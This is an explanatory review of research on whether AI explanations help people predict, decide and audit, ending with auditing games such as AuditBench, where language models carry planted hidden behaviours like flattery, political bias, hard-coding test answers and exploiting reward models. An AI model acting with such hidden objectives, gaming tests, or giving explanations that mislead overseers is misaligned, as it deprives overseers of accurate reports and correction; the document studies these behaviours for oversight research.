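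Open-ended tasks such as summarising can have many possible outputs, so *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts an output as correctly predicted if it falls within the set the observer expects. A vague explanation could succeed by allowing almost any output, so the paper counts only cases where the explanation greatly narrows that set.

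### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, restores the comparison with an observer who hasn't seen the explanation. Its measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

NSG = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.27. A rise from 0.90 to 0.98 is also a gain of 0.08, but NSG is 0.8 because the gain removes most of the remaining errors. A negative NSG means the explanation makes predictions worse.

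The result depends on which new inputs are used to test the observer's predictions. Changing one feature at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a woman in her thirties who went through menopause after 40. Inputs that differ too much from the original test something other than the explanation. If a model explains its answer that a hummingbird outweighs a pea by comparing their weights, an observer still can't predict whether it will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because that depends on what weight the model attributes to the bill.

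The researchers therefore mostly used pairs of real records that differ in at most two features, such as two patients who differ only in age and blood pressure. Six datasets covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, employees leaving their jobs and bank marketing. A seventh contained generated dilemmas about self-driving cars. The researchers used 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in total.

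The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model answered the first question in a pair and explained its answer. Five language models then acted as observers and predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation.

Every model's explanations helped predict its behavior. Average accuracy was 64% to 75% without them and 70% to 82% with them. NSG ranged from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Larger models did better within the Qwen family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary ones. GPT-5.2 scored 35%, and Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 28%.

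No observer could reach an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. An observer that always predicted Qwen3-32B's most common answer would reach 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations. The Qwen models' explanations to users had higher NSG than their reasoning, even though the reasoning averaged 722 words and the explanations 135.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. NSG was 43% on the diabetes questions but 6% on the driving dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations scored −30%.

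The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five observers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the larger models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. The count may overstate the harm explanations do, because it can include cases where the observers would have predicted wrongly anyway.

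### Would another model's explanation do as well?

To test whether any sensible explanation of the same answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. The table covers the top three models in each family.

| Model family | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
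| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, by a statistically clear 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The paper takes this as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders don't. But the substitutes achieved 88% to 95% of the NSG, so an overseer could get most of the benefit by asking a different model to explain the same answer. That part of the gain doesn't depend on anything peculiar to the model the overseer is checking.

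Hong and Roth (*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, 2026) found a larger difference, though most of the gain again carried over to other models. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. When given Llama 3 8B's chain of thought, GPT-5 mini exactly predicted Llama's own answers 24.0 percentage points more often, and the other two models' answers an average of 18.2 points more often.

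The form of the explanation also mattered. Naming the sentence that most influenced the answer raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential token made almost no difference. When another model rewrote the attribution results in more fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points.

Hong and Roth also tried a different test, in which they trained a smaller model on the explanations and then had it predict the answers. The results of the two tests agreed well for chains of thought but correlated weakly or negatively for attributions. An evaluator could therefore reach different conclusions about the same attributions by changing the test.

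### Is predictive gain the same as faithfulness?

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* treats NSG as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can be faithful or informative without being both. A true explanation gets an NSG of zero if it is empty or predictable. An evaluator who sees only the zero can't tell whether the explanation needs to be more accurate or more specific.

A false explanation can also get a positive score. Suppose a loan model refuses everyone from certain postcodes, but its explanation is that it refuses people on low incomes. If most people in those postcodes have low incomes, the explanation will help observers predict refusals but hide the fault from an auditor.

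One reply is that nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, and users benefit from explanations mainly by learning how the model will treat similar inputs. A false explanation should also lead to wrong predictions on inputs where the stated reason and the real one imply different decisions, such as a well-paid applicant from a refused postcode. This is a good reply if the test contains enough of these inputs. If it doesn't, a high NSG shows that the explanations help predict the model on the inputs tested, but an overseer still needs separate evidence that they are true.

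Another objection is that the score depends on the observer. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weakest observer, Qwen3-32B, from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. They raised the accuracy of the strongest, Gemini 3 Flash, from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of 23%.

Part of the gain came from correcting observers' bias toward predicting a change. When the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the time with them. An explanation might therefore raise the score just by making observers less likely to predict a change, which could be one reason other models' explanations worked so well.

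The observers largely agreed about which models had the better explanations. As with V-information, it is reasonable for the result to depend on who receives the explanation, but an overseer should use observers about as capable as whoever will read the explanations. The overseer should also use inputs like those that matter to the decision. In a further test with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the researchers allowed the two records to differ in up to three and then up to five features.

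### A fault in 1% of cases

Revealing a rare fault can add almost nothing to an explanation's average gain in prediction accuracy. Suppose a loan model wrongly refuses strong applicants from one postcode, who make up 1% of the test cases. Without an explanation, the observer predicts 70% of outputs correctly but gets every one of these refusals wrong. Explanation A describes how the model treats income and debt and improves the observer's predictions only on the ordinary cases, while Explanation B reveals only the fault.

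| Test cases | Accuracy without explanation | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% involve the fault | 70% | 78% (NSG 0.27) | 71% (NSG 0.03) |
| Half involve the fault | 35% | 39% (NSG 0.06) | 85% (NSG 0.77) |

In the first test, A scores eight times as high as B, although only B would help an auditor who is looking for discrimination. An evaluator might not even detect B's benefit, because the measurements are imprecise. In the study of 18 models, the confidence interval for each model's NSG typically extended 2 to 3 percentage points either side of the estimate, even with 7,000 pairs.

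Mayne and colleagues acknowledge in their paper that NSG measures the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. In a summary of the work, they also call for test sets about alignment, since their questions on health, business and ethics are only loosely related to AI safety.

Including more cases that involve the fault reverses the ranking, as the second row shows. But the evaluator has to already suspect the fault to choose those cases.

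### Unexpected behaviour in real conversations

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected test cases without choosing the faults in advance. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users, and had a language model look for unexpected behaviour. That model then edited each prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

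In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function that produces random numbers in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigating model renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently caused the error.

An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, read each conversation and judged whether a particular edit would substantially change the model's behaviour. In some runs, it could also make up to five queries to a tool that reads the model's activations. The researchers tested activation oracles, a natural language autoencoder and sparse autoencoders on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-8B. None of the tools made the observer more accurate than reading the conversation alone did. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as observers.

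The tools' outputs nearly always described both the concept that the edit would change and the behaviour, but lacked the connection between them. Among the edits that did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly included a causal link between the two in only 0.6% of cases. The descriptions could therefore have been accurate about what the model represented and still left the observer to guess what caused the behaviour.

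Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their own behaviour. On new cases, these explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. An evaluator who used only weak observers would have approved explanations that made a stronger overseer less accurate.

The study found no evidence of special self-knowledge either. When Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B learned from the same data about one of them, the other could predict that model's behaviour as well as the model itself could. This doesn't directly contradict the small advantage in the NSG study, which compared written explanations and included much larger models.

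The test was deliberately hard, since even the false claims were about edits that the investigating model had considered promising. Nobody knows how accurate an observer could be without trying the edits. Anyone who can run the model can try them, so the researchers regard the test as a substitute for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested but never said so. They consider failure on the checkable cases a bad sign for the harder ones.

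## What happens when people use explanations to decide

An explanation that helps people predict a model doesn't always help them make decisions with it. In 2020, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested both kinds of task and found that results from the prediction tasks didn't carry over to the decisions. Researchers therefore also test explanations by giving them to some of the people making a decision and withholding them from others.

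### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments supplied 370 effect sizes, because many tested several versions of a system or measured performance in several ways. The effect size is Hedges' g, the difference between two average results divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

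People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23). Explanations made no detectable difference to the second comparison, where g was −0.25 for the 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. In one study the paper describes, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, an AI again scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to ignore the AI. If so, an overseer who is worse than the model at its task will find it harder to judge when to ignore the model.

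The experiments with explanations differed from those without in many other ways, so comparing their averages can't isolate the effect of explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) compared people who received AI advice with an explanation to people in the same experiments who received only the advice. Across 27 articles, with 7,706 participants in this comparison, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that is an improvement of 0.9 percentage points.

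Even this gain may be overstated. The gain was 0.28 in studies at high risk of bias, such as those with unclear randomisation or selective reporting. In studies at low risk it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Haag also compared explained advice with no advice and found a gain of 0.52. A researcher who makes only this second comparison will credit the explanation with a benefit that comes almost entirely from the advice.

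These analyses mostly cover classifiers and other systems that predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) automates the process with AI agents that find papers, read them and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and again did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35), although only 171 of the effect sizes allowed the second comparison.

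People working with AI gained more over people working alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is weak evidence that explanations help. The analysis compared different experiments, the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests, and the systems that gave explanations may have given better advice.

### Reasons without content

An average over many experiments also hides whether people responded to the content of an explanation or only to being given one. The psychologist Ellen Langer and two colleagues studied this question in an experiment published in 1978. They had people ask others at a photocopier to let them go first. They counted the favour as small if the asker had fewer pages to copy than the other person. The table shows how many agreed.

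| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The second reason, having to make copies, contains no information because it is true of everybody at a photocopier. It worked as well as a real reason when the favour was small but had no effect when the favour was large. Each figure comes from only 15 to 25 people. Valerie Folkes partly repeated the experiment in 1985 and found that people were more willing to help if the reason was outside the asker's control, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content.

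In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebic explanations, which look like reasons but convey nothing, in software. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food with real explanations, placebic ones, or none. The placebic explanations led to about as much trust as the real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a fair-sized difference.

A placebo explanation has to look plausible to work. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2019 study of 60 people in which meaningless explanations made it harder for users to see how well a system performed.

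Placebos can even improve decisions. In the hotel-review experiment, which Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan ran in 2019, randomly highlighted words raised accuracy by 7 percentage points in the reanalysis by Guo and colleagues. A little algebra shows how this could happen. Let p be the AI's accuracy and a the share of cases in which a person gives the same answer as the AI. If the person agrees equally often when the AI is right and when it is wrong, then on a yes-or-no question

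accuracy = a p + (1 − a)(1 − p).

The second term is there because a person who disagrees with a wrong AI must be right. Raising the agreement rate a by Δ raises accuracy by Δ(2p − 1). The AI in this experiment was right 87% of the time, so each extra percentage point of agreement added 0.74 points of accuracy. To gain 7 points, people only had to copy the AI about 9.5 points more often. They didn't need to learn anything about the reviews or the model. People working alone were right 51% of the time, so they lost little by setting aside their own judgement.

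The same response would be harmful with a bad model. If the model were right only 40% of the time, copying it 9.5 percentage points more often would lower accuracy by 1.9 points.

### Why ratings miss empty explanations

Researchers often ask people how much they trust a system, how satisfied they are with an explanation, or how well they feel they understand it. Suppose a lender's tool attaches the sentence "this decision reflects the applicant's financial profile" to every decision by every model. An auditor who has seen only one explanation of one model could reasonably call it clear, relevant and true, and would have no way to know that it is generic.

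A rating compares an explanation with what the reader expects an explanation to look like. In work published in 2025, Joe Shymanski and colleagues found that users rated placebic explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information, as satisfying as ones they could act on. Asking readers whether they already knew what an explanation told them would help identify predictable explanations, but generic ones are much harder to catch this way.

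Studies still commonly rely on people's ratings of explanations. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) had a language model explain seven kinds of chart from explainable-AI tools. People's perceived understanding rose for all seven, and their perceived trust rose clearly for six. They may have understood the charts better, or they may have found it reassuring to see a fluent paragraph next to a confusing chart.

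*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) notes growing criticism of self-report scales and instead measures reliance, meaning how people use the AI's advice. Counterfactuals that gave a range of values increased reliance compared with no explanation, but only when participants could see all the important features. Behaviour is better evidence than a questionnaire, but random highlights can increase reliance too, so researchers also need to know whether the decisions improved.

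### An adviser no better than the user

Many of the early successes of explanations came from people copying an AI that was more accurate than they were. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which explanations had helped and found that the AI alone would nearly always have done better still. In one study of house prices, people's average error was $331,000 on their own and $232,000 with the AI's help, while the AI's own error was $200,000.

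They therefore set up a test in which people had nothing to gain from simply copying the AI. They chose examples on which the AI and people were about equally accurate, at 84% for judging whether beer and book reviews were positive and 65% for questions from the US law school admission test. The study had 1,626 participants. For reviews, they earned 5 cents per correct answer and a bonus of at least 50 cents if they got more than 90% right, which nobody could do by always agreeing with the AI.

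One group saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as "62.7%". Other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, some saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer, some saw highlights for both answers, and some saw an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI was unsure. LIME produced some of the highlights, and a researcher chose others by hand. For the law questions, the explanations were short written arguments.

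On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%. When they also saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they scored 89%, higher than either people or the AI alone. When highlights for the AI's answer were added, they scored 88%. No kind of explanation clearly improved on showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

The average combines two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on those reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they learned to be sceptical as a result.

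Participants' opinions were a poor guide to whether the explanations improved their decisions. In the beer task, 70% of people who saw hand-written adaptive explanations said the AI's assistance had helped them, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. For law questions the figures were 63% and 45%, although the two groups were almost equally accurate.

These results are about 2020 models, and a current language model would probably do far better than the participants on all three tasks. But a confidence score is still a good baseline for testing explanations. It is short, and if it is well calibrated, users can learn from it how likely the advice is to be right in each case.

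*Beyond Predictions* (2025) found a similar pattern with several kinds of message from an AI helper. People without a helper scored 0.780 on average. Those who saw its decisions scored 0.790, and those who also saw a message about its 80% accuracy scored 0.796. Neither gain was statistically significant. People who saw the helper's confidence scored 0.825, and those who saw its assessment of its own strengths and weaknesses scored 0.815, both significantly better than people without a helper. The groups didn't differ in how well they said they understood the helper, so a questionnaire about understanding would not have shown the improvement.

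More persuasive wording doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with a neutral explanation and lower when a language model had written the explanation to be either more or less persuasive. The analysis was exploratory, but it is a warning for overseers whose explanations come from a company that wants their approval.

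Researchers often describe such results as overreliance, meaning that someone accepted advice that turned out to be wrong. Jessica Hullman, a co-author of Guo and colleagues' work, objected to this definition in a 2023 blog discussion. If a person correctly judges that the AI is more likely to be right than they are, accepting its advice is the best choice even if the advice proves wrong, so the definition doesn't separate bad luck from bad judgement. The safer conclusion from Bansal and colleagues' study is that explanations didn't improve decisions overall.

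### Fraud analysts at work

Crowdworkers who judge beer reviews are very different from auditors or regulators. Two studies used a closer match, professional fraud analysts who decide whether an online shop should accept or refuse a payment.

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Sérgio Jesus and colleagues worked with a fraud-prevention system already in use. Its model gave each payment a risk score, and analysts reviewed the payments whose scores were least certain. The researchers tested three levels of information: the transaction data alone, the data with the score, and the data with the score and an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter.

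Analysts were most accurate, and slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score made them faster but less accurate. Each kind of explanation recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Someone who had compared only the score with and without explanations would have concluded that explanations work.

The analysts liked LIME least, and the researchers thought this was probably because its explanations varied so little from one payment to the next. People who read many explanations can apparently notice when they are all alike, which someone rating only one can't do.

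Kasun Amarasinghe and colleagues redesigned the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022). Three professional analysts again reviewed real transactions with different amounts of information, including explanations from the same three tools. The new study added explanations from an improvised method to check whether the established tools did any better. The most important change was to make the test more like the business, including by measuring the financial cost of decisions instead of counting mistakes.

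A missed fraud can cost the shop far more than a lost sale, but a count of mistakes treats them as equal. The first study found a partial benefit from explanations, but after the redesign made the test more realistic, the researchers found no evidence that any of the explanation tools improved the analysts' decisions.

Both studies included too few analysts to support strong claims about fraud analysts in general. Together, they show how easily the choice of baseline and measure of success can change conclusions about whether an explanation is useful, even when the people, tools and task stay nearly the same.

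### A cue that nobody suspects

Unlike the analysts, who were judging payments, an auditor has to judge the model, often without knowing what might be wrong with it. Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied this situation in 2022 by training image models on data with an artificial cue, so they could be sure the models relied on it. Some cues were easy to see, such as a tag in the picture, and others were not, such as a blurred background. The researchers then tested whether three kinds of explanation (heatmaps, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples) would reveal the cue to someone who didn't know it existed.

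None of the explanations was effective when the user didn't already know about the cue, and they did especially badly when the cue was blur. As with the foxes' ears, a heatmap can show that the model used the background but not that it was responding to the blur. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a suspicious cue that the model did not use. An auditor who trusted the heatmaps could have rejected a good model and approved a bad one.

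These were image models and tools from before the current generation, but the difficulty applies more widely. An explanation detailed enough to confirm a suspected problem may be too coarse to reveal one that nobody suspects.

### Well-written text about unreliable forecasts

Newer tools turn attribution scores into readable prose, which people tend to rate highly. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text improves decisions. It used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of human judges and collected 2,730 judgments in total.

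The model being explained predicted a French household's electricity use for the coming week, based on the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. SHAP scored these inputs, and one of the two language models described the forecast and the scores in at most six bullet points. In an earlier study, text produced this way scored 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for quality, depending on which language model wrote it. The table splits the last of the five tasks into two rows.

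| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same, in a test that also included text about the wrong week | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast moves when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five solved examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
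| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The text made no statistically clear difference in any of the first four tasks. In the second task, people answered correctly about as often with text about the wrong week (45.8%) as with the right text. But these estimates are imprecise. The results for the first task are compatible with the text halving the odds of a correct answer or raising them by nearly half.

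The text was also unlikely to help much because the judges already had the SHAP scores it described. A language model can read a list of scores without help, so these judges could largely predict what the text would say. A person who can't interpret SHAP scores might gain more from it, or might be more easily impressed. Lukassen and colleagues think the problem could be worse with people, but they haven't tested this.

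The last row is the most important for oversight. To create unreliable forecasts, the researchers falsified the inputs, making the household's recent consumption look too low in the cold months and too high in the warm ones. The model calculated its forecast from the false figures, SHAP correctly scored their contributions, and the text accurately described the scores. The explanation therefore showed how the forecast followed from the inputs, but the judge needed to know whether the inputs made sense.

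Judges called fewer forecasts unreliable when they had the text. The share fell from 5% to 1.7% for normal forecasts and from 30% to 15% for falsified ones. Their remaining warnings were somewhat more likely to be correct, but they now missed 85% of the falsified forecasts. An evaluator who tested the text only on normal data would have seen a small improvement.

According to the paper's abstract, the text also inflates confidence, and the mere presence of text is the cause. The detailed results support this less firmly. In the first task, the text's own effect on confidence was not statistically significant. In the second, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.81 to 3.95 with the right text and to 3.90 with text from the wrong week, but the increase to 3.90 just missed the usual threshold for significance. The loss of suspicion about falsified data is the stronger finding,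 though it comes from one household, one way of falsifying the inputs, and two judge models that are no longer among the best.

### When people can check the answer

Some explanations clearly do help. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with people doing tasks from their own jobs. Workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of electronic products for defects, and 113 US radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI system's score, and half of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the image areas that contributed to the score.

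| | Factory workers, score only | Factory workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Correct predictions accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Both the factory workers and the radiologists improved, and neither group took longer. The factory workers became better at telling good predictions from bad ones, and nearly three quarters of those with heatmaps outperformed the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% (the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case, here defective and faultless products). The radiologists mainly agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This helped overall because the AI's balanced accuracy was 82.2%.

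The difference may come from how easily each group could check a prediction. Factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside the one they were inspecting. If the heatmap marked a corner of the circuit board, they could compare it with the same corner in the picture and see whether a component was missing. A radiologist who looks at a marked area on an X-ray still has to decide whether a faint shadow is a lesion. Neither experiment included random heatmaps, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from what the heatmaps marked.

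In a 2023 paper, Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld proposed a general theory that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify that the AI's answer is correct. They argued that describing the AI's reasoning doesn't by itself make this possible. Most explanations in the experiments they reviewed didn't let people verify the answer, and for many tasks no explanation can. For example, highlighting words in a loan application doesn't let anyone confirm that the applicant will repay.

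A maze is the ideal case for an explanation because a drawn path is easy to check. A person may need minutes to confirm that an AI has named the correct exit, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes in five experiments with 731 people, published in 2023, and found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation was easy to check. People seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

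The theory fits many of the results, but the word "only" is too strong. The decision-theoretic approach of Guo and colleagues implies a weaker condition, that the explanation must improve people's decisions on average. It can do this without showing whether any particular answer is right. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time and a person 80%. In 60% of cases the AI gives a kind of explanation that goes with 95% accuracy, and in the other 40% it gives a kind that goes with 67.5%. A person who follows the AI in the first group and decides alone in the second will be right 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 80% = 89% of the time, which is better than either alone.

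Fok and Weld could call this partial verification, which would make the disagreement mostly about words, but the choice of condition would still matter in practice. Someone who insists on full verification would give up on using explanations to help predict loan repayments or disease, while someone who accepts the weaker condition would look for explanations that vary with the AI's reliability. People can use such explanations only after learning which kinds go with right answers.

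Berger, Burton and colleagues looked for evidence of such learning in the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis, in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025). Only ten had conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, with a 95% interval of −0.48 to −0.11). When people had both, the combination seemed to do better (g = 0.30), but the interval was −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate rests on 24 effect sizes. Berger and colleagues counted 172 of the 370 effect sizes as involving explanations, while the original analysis counted 142.

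None of the papers varied feedback within an experiment, so something else about those studies could be responsible. In Bansal and colleagues' study, participants learned whether they were right after every answer, and they outperformed both the AI and people working alone. But they did just as well with no explanation beyond a confidence score, so a good result in a study with both feedback and explanations doesn't show that the explanations contributed to it.

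The loan auditor can use the postcode test to check the claim that postcode raised refusals, so an explanation containing that claim is valuable mainly for suggesting which of many possible tests to run. But feedback is much harder to get, because an auditor who releases a model with a hidden fault may not hear about it for years, if at all. The auditor therefore has little chance to learn which explanations were worth believing.

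## Whether accurate tools help auditors find hidden faults

Researchers can supply the missing feedback by planting the fault themselves. In an auditing game, they train a model to have a known fault and give it to an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is. The auditor investigates and names a fault, and the researchers know at once whether the answer is right. To score a tool, they run the game many times with it and without it:

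value of the tool = share of games won with it − share won without it.

A report's value of information is how much it raises the auditor's expected score, where naming the right fault scores 1 and naming the wrong one scores 0. Suppose a model has one of four equally common faults, so an auditor who guesses is right 25% of the time. A report that narrows the choice to two faults raises this to 50%, so its value is 0.25. A report that would read the same for all four faults has no value, however accurate it is. Neither does one that repeats what the auditor learned by chatting with the model, or one that describes how the model does arithmetic when the fault concerns politics.

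In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a December 2025 talk, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argues that interpretability research should be judged by measurable tasks tied to safety problems in today's models.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a well-known auditing game in which teams of people looked for a model's hidden objective. The objective was to exploit errors in the reward model, the system that scores a language model's answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. Such games are hard to repeat because people can't play again once they know the answer, so newer studies use AI agents as auditors.

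### Fifty-six models with planted faults

AuditBench is a set of 56 language models made from Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to see, while others appear only in certain situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another hard-codes the expected test answers when it can't solve a programming problem. The four models for each behaviour differ in how the researchers planted it and how rarely the model admits to it.

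The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the audited model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. In each configuration, the auditor plays 16 games against each of the 56 models.

Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. One makes the model continue raw text outside the chat format, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third, prefilling, makes it begin its answer with words the auditor chooses. Each of these three has an assisted version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and returns all the results together. Petri, another black-box tool, holds test conversations based on 106 standard scenarios, and the auditor can read summaries of the 50 that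 looked most concerning or bizarre.

White-box tools read or change a model's activations. They include sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and honesty steering, which pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, assisted | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, assisted | 53.2% |
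| Prefilling, assisted | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Honesty steering did badly partly because it was inaccurate. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Petri's summaries describe real conversations, but auditors who had the summaries won fewer games than auditors with chat alone.

Petri's standard scenarios mostly give the model a chance to commit dramatic sabotage, and few of the planted faults are of that kind. The summaries did help with models that defer to users who are wrong. Auditors identified that fault in 41 of 64 games with Petri and 17 without it. When the fault was withholding information to protect animals, they identified it in 37 games with Petri and 60 of 64 without it.

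The sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation when a user brings up specific legislation. For one version of it, the auditor won 1 of 16 games with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. The feature labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, so the auditor kept asking about AI policy until the bias appeared.

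If the tool did nothing, a gap at least that large in its favour would appear in about one comparison in 130. The researchers picked this case out of 56 models, so luck could explain the result, but that is less likely because the labels were about the right subject. Auditors did better still with other tools on the same model, winning 14 of 16 games with activation oracles and 15 with assisted prefilling or assisted text continuation.

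### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without a full investigation. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a tool's outputs and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. In the other, a judge that already knew the behaviour decided whether each output would reveal it or steer a follow-up investigation towards it. Generic outputs and vague terms that would fit many behaviours didn't count.

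Some tools did well on such tests but didn't help the auditor win. The paper calls this the tool-to-agent gap and proposes three causes.

Auditors may use a tool too little or use it badly. In two thirds of the games that offered unassisted text continuation, the auditor never tried it. Auditors with the prefilling tool often made the model begin with words it would probably have written anyway, so they learned nothing new from its answers. If a tool raises the chance of winning from 35% to 65% when an auditor uses it properly, but only a third of auditors do, the average rises to 45%. An evaluator who looks only at that average will think the tool helps a third as much as it does.

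Tools can also distract auditors. Those who read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of the auditors with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. An ideal reasoner would lose nothing by having the summaries, so the losses come from how the auditors responded to them.

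The third cause is that recognising evidence for a fault is much easier than thinking of the fault. The model that hard-codes test answers is the best example. Its sparse autoencoder features included one labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". The label was correct and concerned the kind of task on which the model cheats. But auditors did not identify the fault from this clue. They asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for hard-coded test answers.

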